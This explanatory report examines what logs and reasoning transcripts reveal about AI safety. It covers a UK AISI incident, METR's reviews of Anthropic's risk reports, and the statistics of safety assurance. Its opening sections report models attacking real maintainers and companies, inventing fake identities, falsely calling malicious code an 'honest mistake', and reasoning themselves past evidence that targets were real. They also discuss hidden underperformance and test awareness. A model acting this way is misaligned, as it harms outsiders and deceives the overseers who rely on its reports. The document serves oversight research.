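### The British incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had its own incident that month. Its *Incident Report* says that on 28 July security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff opened the transcript and found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

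The UK AISI ran the challenge 122 times across seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people or organisations, all in ten of those runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs. The tenth involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI has found no resulting harm. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, and faulty instructions made some runs look impossible to solve by permitted means. But the agent also broke the rules in some runs with sound instructions.

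In the worst run, Mythos 5 invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that when a reviewer objected, the model called the problem an "honest mistake", appeared to correct it, and tried to add the code again. Someone reading only those messages would have seen an apology and a repair, both of which the log of actions contradicted.

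The transcripts explained this incident only after a network monitor had flagged it. Nobody was reading them as the tests ran, so an agent had been misbehaving on and off for up to three days before that first warning. AISI has since introduced real-time monitoring. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that the institute had also scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed.

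### Two readings of the same transcripts

AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of the incident on 23 October. In AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the agent's summary from just before it submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue in a simulated environment. They also asked copies of the model directly whether the attack would harm anyone.

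With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Yet it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still went ahead in three of 25 samples. Asking an agent what it will do is therefore unreliable, and this applies to more than one company's products. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The gap between what the models said and did depended partly on the wording of the question, and was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

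Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 bad arguments that the models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90 per cent of its answers, for example, Mythos 5 pointed to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project, although many human programmers keep such a file. Careless errors would presumably sometimes favour each conclusion, but all 15 arguments favoured the one that let the model carry on. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning". Anthropic had used a similar term, "biased reasoning", in September.

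Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared, and both found that Anthropic's newer models behaved much better. Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). The organisations' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations would be, because they worked from the same transcripts and discussed their findings. Both have promised METR access for an independent review.

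Anthropic and AISI differ on why the newer models did better than Mythos 5. In AISI's larger test, with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, against 1 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and none for Claude Opus 5.5. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed. AISI cannot rule out that the newer models behaved better because they recognised a test. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 mentioned that the exercise might be a test of its conduct in only 2 per cent of runs, while the newer models did so much more often.

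Anthropic has some evidence for its view. In September it reported that more training on good conduct reduced biased reasoning in an evaluation it had not used in training. Both explanations could be partly right. More transcripts like these will probably not settle the question, because researchers detect awareness of a test mainly by reading what the model writes or asking it, and a model might recognise a test without mentioning it. A test that models could not distinguish from ordinary work would be more informative.

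The organisations also differ on where the bias came from. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task, but they had no access to the training records. Anthropic, which has the records, found examples of biased reasoning in transcripts from training but no increase as training went on. It took this as a sign that the training had not directly encouraged the bias. Outsiders cannot verify this until someone other than Anthropic can examine the records.

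A model's statement that it is in a simulation is poor evidence that it is in one, even in ordinary use. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that 0.76 per cent of its internal traffic contained such statements, although the work was real.

### What written reasoning can leave out

A model's written reasoning can leave out what determined its answer. Turpin and colleagues reported this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), and Chen and colleagues found the same problem in later models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Those models are now obsolete, but Anthropic warned in September 2026 that language models still do not always put everything they are thinking into words.

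The replications of the British incident support the same conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues examined the simulated runs in which each model carried on with the attack. The model's reasoning raised the possibility of real harm in 11 to 57 per cent of these runs, depending on the model. Yet when asked directly, most of the models consistently said that the attack would harm a real person, so they were probably able to see the problem. An investigator who finds no mention of harm in the reasoning can't tell whether the model overlooked it or considered it without writing it down.

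Training could also make the reasoning less informative. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions taking a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without doing the job. In every 100 tasks, mentioned shortcuts fall from 40 to 10, but unmentioned ones rise from 10 to 35. The total falls only from 50 to 45, but someone who checked only the reasoning would think three quarters of the shortcuts had gone.

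A developer can avoid this risk by not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. The drawback is that the developer has to leave even plain descriptions of misconduct unpenalised, but the reasoning is more likely to stay informative. An outsider who wants to know how far to trust a model's reasoning should ask whether the developer trained the model on it, because transcripts don't show this.

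A model could also do a job badly without saying so. Suppose a coding agent normally completes 20 per cent of a set of very hard tasks, but only 10 per cent when it has doubts about the purpose of the work, and its reasoning never mentions those doubts. An open refusal would be better, because its users would know to find another way.

Anyone who reads one transcript at a time could easily miss this. The agent fails 80 per cent of the tasks it has no doubts about and 90 per cent of the others, so a single failed task is almost no evidence of whether the agent tried. If the tasks were independent, a tester would need roughly 200 of each kind for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap at the usual level of statistical significance. An audit of a few dozen transcripts could easily find nothing wrong, even if every entry in them was authentic.

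### Why the reasoning is still worth keeping

The main reply to these findings is that imperfect reasoning records still expose a lot of misconduct. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no clear way to verify the reasoning they relied on, because it came from the models they were investigating, but they say the reasoning was "crucial" to understanding the incident at all.

In their larger test, neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 5.5 delivered malicious code to an outsider in any run, so a count of completed attacks would rank them equal and miss a difference in their written reasoning. When Opus 5.5 held back, it mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of bounds, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. If those reasons are roughly accurate, GPT-5.5 could become dangerous in a setting with smaller obstacles, and a log of completed attacks would not show that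 risk in advance.

An agent's written reasoning can also rule out an innocent explanation for its actions. In one of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. The action log alone would have been consistent with an honest mix-up. The reasoning showed that in all four runs the model had recognised the company's systems as real and continued anyway, assuming they were part of the exercise.

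Investigators have reason to give more weight to incriminating passages in an agent's reasoning than to exculpatory ones, much as courts generally give an admission more weight than a denial. If the agent writes that a target is real and then attacks it, that is strong evidence against the agent. A claim that the target is simulated is much weaker evidence in its favour, because the agent might have written this without believing it. Even an apparent admission needs checking against the steps that follow, since a model may be trying out an idea that it then drops. Mythos 5, for example, wrote that PyPI's defences looked like "the REAL internet", then argued itself out of that idea in the next step.

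These records are weaker evidence when the agent could have influenced them, which is one reason the network alert at AISI was useful.

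## Why does a clean record not show that a system is safe?

Suppose the log of BankGPT, the invented mortgage assistant, is complete and accurate, and nobody at the bank can change it. Loan officers have read 3,000 of the assistant's answers and found nothing wrong. The bank's managers still could not justify telling customers that the assistant is safe, because the log covers only past answers and customers care about the answers they will get.

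### One failure against many successes

No record of successes can prove a safety claim, although a single recorded failure can refute one. If the bank claims that BankGPT never recommends a loan the customer cannot afford, three thousand sound recommendations in the log do not show that the claim is true, because the next one may be bad.

One bad answer refutes a claim that the system never gives bad answers. If the bank instead claims that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is bad, one bad answer among 3,000 is consistent with that. A bank would be wise to claim a rate, because language models make some mistakes, but testing a claimed rate of bad answers takes much more evidence than refuting a claim that there are none.

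A long run of success can also end abruptly. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) mention in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the US Bell system's telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

### The rule of three

Simple arithmetic shows how bad BankGPT could still be. If it fails at a rate *p*, and each answer is independent of the others, the chance of *n* clean answers in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual convention is to look for the failure rate at which a record this clean would turn up only 5 per cent of the time:

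(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By what statisticians call the rule of three, an AI assistant that has given 3,000 clean answers and no bad ones could still have a failure rate of 0.1 per cent. If customers use it a million times a day, that is 1,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 3,000 answers are too few to tell.

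Even this modest conclusion needs three assumptions. First, the answers must be independent. If 100 customers each asked one question in 30 slightly different ways, the 3,000 answers might provide little more evidence than 100 independent answers, and the bound would rise to about 3 per cent. Second, the answers must represent future use, which they do not if the bank reviewed only simple enquiries. Third, the reviewers must recognise every failure. If they catch only half, the rate of failures they can see is *p*/2, so the bound doubles to 0.2 per cent. If they cannot recognise some kind of failure, the record puts no limit on how often it occurs.

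By the same arithmetic, it takes a very long clean record to show that disasters are rare. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. If deaths did occur, estimating the rate to within 20 per cent would take the same fleet about 400 years. Safer cars are harder to assess because there are fewer failures to count.

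Common harms take far fewer miles to test. Drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without a reported injury would show that the cars did no worse on injuries. A larger fleet of 10,000 cars could also drive 275 million miles in about six and a half weeks. But a fleet of that size is close to ordinary commercial use, so the public would already be bearing the risk that the test was meant to measure.

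Aircraft software has to meet a far stricter requirement. Littlewood and Strigini cite a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure over 30 years. They show that if someone with no prior opinion about a program sees it run for *t* hours without failing, they should give even odds that it will run for another *t* hours without failing. Even odds on a billion hours would therefore require watching the program run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

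Littlewood and Strigini accept that engineers have good reasons for their prior opinions, since they know the design and may have built similar systems, but find that these opinions help less than one might hope. Someone who tests for only 1,000 hours and wants even odds on a million must more or less believe in the million hours before the test begins. Past projects don't justify such a strong belief. If a method has worked in all of *n* earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it works next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 90 per cent after eight successes out of eight.

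### How likely was the record to reveal a fault?

A clean record is evidence of safety only to the extent that an unsafe system would be unlikely to produce one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 of 1,000 systems are unsafe, so each has a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe before it is reviewed. Of the 800 safe systems, 98 per cent produce a clean record, and the other 2 per cent have a minor failure that looks worse than it is. Under a weak review, 70 per cent of unsafe systems also produce a clean record, while under a thorough review only 10 per cent do. A clean record therefore lowers the chance that a system is unsafe to about 15 per cent under the weak review and about 2.5 per cent under the thorough one.

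| | Weak review | Searching review |
|---|---|---|
| Safe systems with a clean record | 784 | 784 |
| Unsafe systems with a clean record | 140 | 20 |
| Chance that a system with a clean record is unsafe | 15% | 2.5% |
| Chance that a system with a recorded failure is unsafe | 79% | 92% |

A clean record from the weak review lowers the chance that the system is unsafe only from 20 to about 15 per cent, while a recorded failure raises it to 79 per cent. In this form, the asymmetry between failures and successes also applies to claims about rates. A clean record from the searching review is also useful evidence that the system is safe.

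People will disagree about the starting figure. A sceptic who starts at 50 per cent would end at about 42 per cent after a clean record from the weak review and about 9 per cent after one from the searching review. But the sceptic and the bank can agree that a clean record from the searching review is much stronger evidence, so it is useful to measure how strong the evidence from a review is.

The bank could measure how often its loan officers catch bad answers by slipping 100 answers it knows to be bad into the pile they review. If they catch 90, a clean record deserves much more weight than if they catch 30. Planted faults are probably easier to spot than real ones, since somebody had to think of them first, so the test will tend to overstate how many real faults the reviewers catch. The review method also has to be able to detect the fault. For example, a monitor that reads only an agent's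 written reasoning will miss whatever the agent left out of it.

### New versions and new uses

Everything so far assumes that BankGPT stays the same. If the bank replaces version 3 with version 4, the 3,000 clean answers came from a system that customers no longer use. They are still some evidence about version 4, because the two versions probably have a lot in common, but nobody can say how strong that evidence is.

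Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix may introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do. They see no way to regain confidence except to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure caused by the fix. A developer that updates its model every month may therefore never build a long record for any version. Freezing the system would give a longer record but leave known faults in place.

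New uses cause a similar problem even if the software does not change. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program is reliable only in a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to predict its reliability in one environment from tests in another. If the bank tested BankGPT on first-time buyers and then offers it to retired people who want to borrow against their homes, the old record may be a poor guide to how it will perform for them.

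Evaluators also cannot test software on a few extreme cases and assume that it handles everything in between, as engineers can with many physical structures. An engineer who has seen a bridge carry 40 tonnes can be fairly confident that it will carry 30. But a program that handles incomes of £40,000 and £60,000 correctly may still fail at £50,000, because small changes to its input can have large effects.

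### Failures between components

A commercial AI system usually combines a model with filters, databases and other services, often from different companies. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) argues that many evaluations test these parts separately and so miss failures that arise when they interact.

In one hypothetical example, a company provides a mental health chatbot for its staff. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the case as a crisis. A language model then writes a therapeutic reply suited to a crisis, and the company ends up with a formal report about an employee who had only had a stressful afternoon. The database and the model could each have a clean record, because the database retrieved real messages and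 the model's reply fit the classification it received.

Testing the whole chatbot, from the employee's message to the final report, could expose this failure if the testers thought of such a message. But Neumann and Singh note that a test of the finished application does not explain how the outcome came about. Each company usually sees only the part it controls, so finding the cause may require records from several companies. Each optional component also doubles the number of possible configurations. A system with ten has 1,024, and a clean record from one configuration may not apply to the others.

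Adding a safety filter can help less than it seems to, because the filter and the model may fail on the same questions. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one question in 100, and a filter misses one dangerous answer in 100. If these failures were independent, a dangerous answer would reach a customer once in 10,000 questions. Littlewood and Strigini explain that engineers should not assume independence, because even programs written by separate teams to do the same job tend to fail on the same inputs. Some inputs are difficult for everyone. If the questions that mislead the model also produce answers that mislead the filter, the combined failure rate could be much closer to one in 100.

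### What certification adds

A certificate needs a standard, a scope and a responsible body, and a log does not supply them. For BankGPT, the standard would have to state which outcomes count as failures and how many are tolerable, and the scope might be version 3 for existing customers who want to buy a home. Somebody also has to argue that the evidence shows the system meets the standard.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For BankGPT, the main claim might be that fewer than one conversation in 10,000 leads to a loan the customer cannot afford. By the rule of three, the bank would need 30,000 clean conversations to support this from the log alone. But human loan officers make the final decision, and if they catch nine in ten of the assistant's bad recommendations, the assistant only has to make them in fewer than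 one conversation in 1,000. The bank would then need only 3,000 clean conversations.

The argument now depends on the officers catching nine in ten of the assistant's mistakes, so the bank has to show that they do. Its evidence should come from real mistakes, because officers who easily spot a crude error may miss a plausible one. The main advantage of writing the argument down is that critics can see this dependence and challenge it. The main disadvantage is that the developer usually writes it and is tempted to collect only supporting evidence, so an independent reviewer needs the underlying records as well as the finished case.

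Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar approach in the British nuclear industry. Under draft guidance from 1991, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in every 10,000 times it was needed. Designers who needed a safer plant had to add separate protection instead of claiming that the software was more reliable. This way, nobody has to demonstrate a level of reliability that can't be demonstrated, although the extra protection costs money.

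Certifiers don't always have an argument this good. Littlewood and Strigini quote guidance for civil airliner software that set no numerical limit on software errors, because the available methods did not give reliable enough results. The guidance asked for good practice and documentation, which Littlewood and Strigini thought fell far short of the assurance needed. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but states that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult. Even a certificate from a competent body can therefore depend heavily on how carefully the engineers worked.

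That is still more relevant to a product's safety than some certificates AI companies can obtain. For example, an outside body can certify that a company meets ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. The standard covers AI management systems, meaning the policies and processes an organisation uses to manage its work with AI.

| | Safety case | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |
|---|---|---|
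| Subject | One system in a stated use | An organisation's way of managing AI |
| Main question | Is this system acceptably safe here? | Does the organisation have the required processes and follow them? |
| Typical evidence | Test results, failure rates, evidence that safeguards work | Policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits |
| What would refute it | A failure rate above the stated limit | A required process that staff do not follow |

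A bank could follow every required process, assess the risk of bad mortgage advice, and wrongly decide that the risk was acceptable. Its certificate could remain valid, because the certifier never judged the advice. A customer who reads that the bank has "certified AI management" might easily assume that the certifier had. The certificate has some value, because a bank with good processes is more likely to act on complaints and keep the records that a safety case needs, but it is at best indirect evidence about any one system.

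### Properties that can be proved

Statistics are unnecessary if someone can prove the property. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic and the company Theorem started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of machine-generated inputs and check for crashes. A library that passes a fuzz test has the kind of clean record that the rule of three describes.

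The researchers expressed what each test checked as a precise mathematical statement, such as "the program exits normally on every input." Claude then wrote a proof of each statement, and Rocq, a proof-checking program, verified it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs rule out crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions for every input under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all.

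The project also showed that software with a clean testing record can still contain many errors. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Anthropic says that some of the bugs had gone undetected for years.

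In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini identified two problems with relying on proofs. A proof can contain mistakes, and it applies to a formal description of a product, which may not match the real product. They expected better techniques to greatly reduce mistakes in proofs, and computer checking has done so. They also wrote that proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance about small, well-understood problems, but did not yet do so for any problem. Proofs may now give that assurance about crashes in ordinary software libraries.

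EconoTimes explains that the proofs assume a simplified computer with a RISC-V processor, a model of how Linux behaves, a fixed amount of memory, and programs that do one thing at a time. The proofs do not rule out other kinds of bugs. For example, a library for calculating mortgage payments could be proven never to crash and still use the wrong interest rate.

People who work on verification make the same point. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) welcome AI-written proofs as a way to find bugs, but say the hard part is now deciding what to prove and how to model the system. Their employer sells verification, so they have a commercial reason to stress the part that still needs experts, but the limits of the October proofs support their claim. Verification may also cover only part of a product. In *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, Gunton (2026) discusses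 a bug in a system where a team had proved strong security properties of only certain parts.

Nobody can currently prove that BankGPT's advice is always suitable, because that would first require a mathematical definition of "suitable" that covered divorces, irregular incomes and everything else customers mention. But someone might well be able to prove that the ordinary software around the model never submits a loan application without a loan officer's approval. Although that proof would not show that the officer had read the application, it would support the safety case more than any number of logged approvals, because it would also cover future applications.

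### Records as an alarm

Another good reply is that a record can make a system safer without proving that it is safe. Suppose an update to BankGPT causes bad advice in one answer in 1,000, or 1,000 bad answers a day. Loan officers review a random 3,000 answers every day and catch half of the bad ones they see. They have about a 78 per cent chance (1 − 0.9995³⁰⁰⁰) of catching at least one on the first day, and a 95 per cent chance by the end of the second. A bank that relied on complaints might take six months to notice, by which time BankGPT would have given about 180,000 bad answers.

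The same daily sample is therefore more useful for detecting faults than for certifying safety. One day's sample cannot rule out a failure rate of 0.2 per cent, but daily sampling will probably expose a fault with a rate of 0.1 per cent within two days. This is a strong argument for keeping continuous records, even if nobody uses them to certify the system.

Reporting a flaw is useful only if somebody fixes it. Anthropic (2026) reports on its vulnerability disclosure page that by 2 November it had told the maintainers of 680 open-source projects about 5,087 security flaws. It knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, about 12 per cent. Some of the disclosures may have been recent, and maintainers may have fixed flaws without telling Anthropic, so the true share could be higher. Still, AI can evidently find flaws faster than many maintainers can fix them.

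Correcting faults also brings diminishing returns, because the common ones appear first. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose only about 3.7-fold. They also cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. One customer could safely ignore such a fault, but it would cause about 200 errors a year across a million copies running all the time.

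Early correction works best for harms that are frequent, visible and fairly small. It helps much less with a failure that nobody can undo, such as an agent deleting the only copy of a hospital's patient records. The log contains nothing to correct until the first such failure has happened, which is too late for those patients. Evaluators such as METR therefore also have to consider whether a model can cause that kind of harm, and what would stop it from doing so.

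## What have outside evaluators concluded from the records AI developers showed them?

Anthropic publishes risk reports, a kind of safety case in which it assesses how likely its AI models are to contribute to a catastrophe. It removes some of the evidence before publication, but METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and reviews such reports, has seen much of the removed material. In every review it published between October 2025 and November 2026, METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion about the risk, but it became much more critical of Anthropic's argument for that conclusion.

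### The pilot review

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues considered whether the company's models might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe, for example by poisoning their successors' training data or escaping the company's control. They judged the risk very low but not fully negligible.

Anthropic gave three general reasons. Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took longer than tens of minutes. It could not reliably hide its reasoning or evidence of what it had done on such tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

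According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the evaluators saw the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and sample data from Anthropic's tests of the model's conduct. They also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that the company had not penalised the model during training for mentioning deception or other misconduct in its written reasoning.

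Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on the written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The first answer may well have been honest, but it was unreliable, and a reader of the public report could not have made Anthropic investigate further.

The review offered much less protection against deliberate deception. METR got permission to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but by the time it published it had managed only one interview, in which it noticed no substantial inconsistencies. METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power used for each model. It acknowledged that its methods would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review.

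METR mostly agreed with the three reasons, but thought Anthropic was too confident about the second. A model that cannot conceal a complicated plan might still act on a bad motive without writing it down, especially if training had discouraged it from disclosing such motives. The model might also recognise a test without mentioning it, which would make its good behaviour in tests less informative. METR still thought serious sabotage was unlikely, because Opus 4 had limited capabilities and earlier models had given little cause for concern.

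Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR found them small, clearly marked and justified on balance, because the redacted details could have helped competitors or people trying to misuse the models. It recommended that Anthropic at least summarise the redacted evidence about how much more capable Opus 4 was than its predecessor, and the final report did so. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist. Its non-disclosure agreement let Anthropic review the text before publication, but Anthropic made no changes.

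### Agreement for reasons outside the report

In early 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, using a copy that included five passages missing from the public version (METR, 2026). It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it doubted that Anthropic's alignment assessment, which tests whether the model behaves as intended, was sensitive enough. The assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour, and the model might have recognised that it was being tested, so METR suspected that other misbehaviour had gone undetected.

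METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That reason was weaker than it looked, because an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outsiders' systems during a test in January, which Anthropic did not discover until August. METR's statement was accurate, since it referred to public use, but neither METR nor Anthropic knew the model's full history. In the pilot review, METR had advised Anthropic to put more effort into documenting incidents and to share them with reviewers, because the strength of a claim to have found no worrying incidents depends on how hard someone has looked.

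In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of another report, in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. This time METR accepted the conclusion but said the report did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and to Anthropic counting one missing response as negative.

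A single response can matter in a small survey. Suppose a company asks 16 researchers whether a model could replace one of them, and 15 say no while one leaves the question blank. If the company reports that all 16 said no, it leaves out someone who may have been the best informed and unsure. An outsider can catch this mistake from the individual responses but not from the total alone.

METR wrote that, based on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. A reader who knew only that METR agreed would therefore have thought much better of the report than METR did. Anthropic planned to revise the report, and METR published a second review that covered the expected changes.

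### The October 2026 review

Anthropic's next risk report came out in August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is, notes that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Misalignment here means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend.

The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) outlines the company's argument that the risk is "low". The argument includes claims that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", that a severe and general fault in a model's aims is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably stop a misaligned model from causing a catastrophe. The report also contains a review of the argument by Claude, but this is hardly independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

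Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 20 October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to alignment training or safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

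The reasons METR accepted matter a good deal for the next model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe requires a model to be capable enough, to have bad aims and to get past the safeguards. If each condition has a one in ten chance and they are independent, the combined chance is one in 1,000. A reviewer who accepts only the capability estimate, and cannot rule out that the other two conditions already hold, can conclude only that the chance is at most one in ten. The reviewer might still call the risk "low" if the capability estimate were much smaller, but that judgement would then depend only on the model not being capable enough, and developers are working hard to make models more capable.

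METR's agreement could therefore become outdated quickly. METR published the review about three months after the date it assessed, and Anthropic had newer models by then. The review gives little reason to expect that a more capable model with the same safeguards would also be low-risk.

METR's access for this review was poor. Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on the internal version of the risk report and described their work as "relatively lightweight". They had agreed to the review before Anthropic announced closer access for evaluators. If Anthropic had misdescribed a test result, the reviewers would have had little chance of noticing.

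This limitation weakens METR's agreement with Anthropic more than its criticism. METR had to assume that Anthropic had described its evidence accurately in order to agree, but it could find the argument inadequate just by reading the company's best case. Even so, the internal version contained more than the public one, and examples in it led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

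Anthropic also had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. It used neither right, and METR made only minor changes after receiving the company's comments, none of which altered its conclusions. The publication of such a critical review is good evidence that Anthropic did not use its power to suppress criticism on this occasion. However, unlike a redaction, which leaves a visible gap in the published review, a veto could leave readers unaware that the review ever existed.

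### How fast is Anthropic improving its models?

Two weeks later METR published work based on far better access. From 12 August to 29 October, it had examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company, who held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

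METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3, and it guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the team agreed with the conclusion.

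Part of the evidence was an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Someone who saw only the benchmark analysis could therefore argue that progress had hardly accelerated. METR's judgement also relied on evidence from inside the company, so it matters a lot whether readers can see that evidence.

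METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing items include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

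METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it, so seeing the evidence might not settle the argument. This makes the redactions a more serious problem, because other experts might have read the same evidence differently. METR thought readers had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

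Anthropic's reply was fairly candid. In a post that Brinsa quotes, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to speed up. This argument has some force, because publishing the details could do harm if faster AI progress is dangerous. But Anthropic also benefits commercially from keeping them secret, and readers cannot tell which reason led to a given redaction.

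### A private estimate and a public one

On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) compared the August risk report with non-public evidence. METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold that Anthropic's safety policy sets for how much AI accelerates progress.

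The public report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

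The public wording may have been literally true, since 1.97 is less than two. But measurement error in such an estimate is far larger than 0.03, so the figure was almost no evidence that the company was below the threshold. METR could point this out only because it had read both versions and could publish something about the difference.

On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones, so the announcement did not resolve METR's question about the July models.

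### Four developers at once

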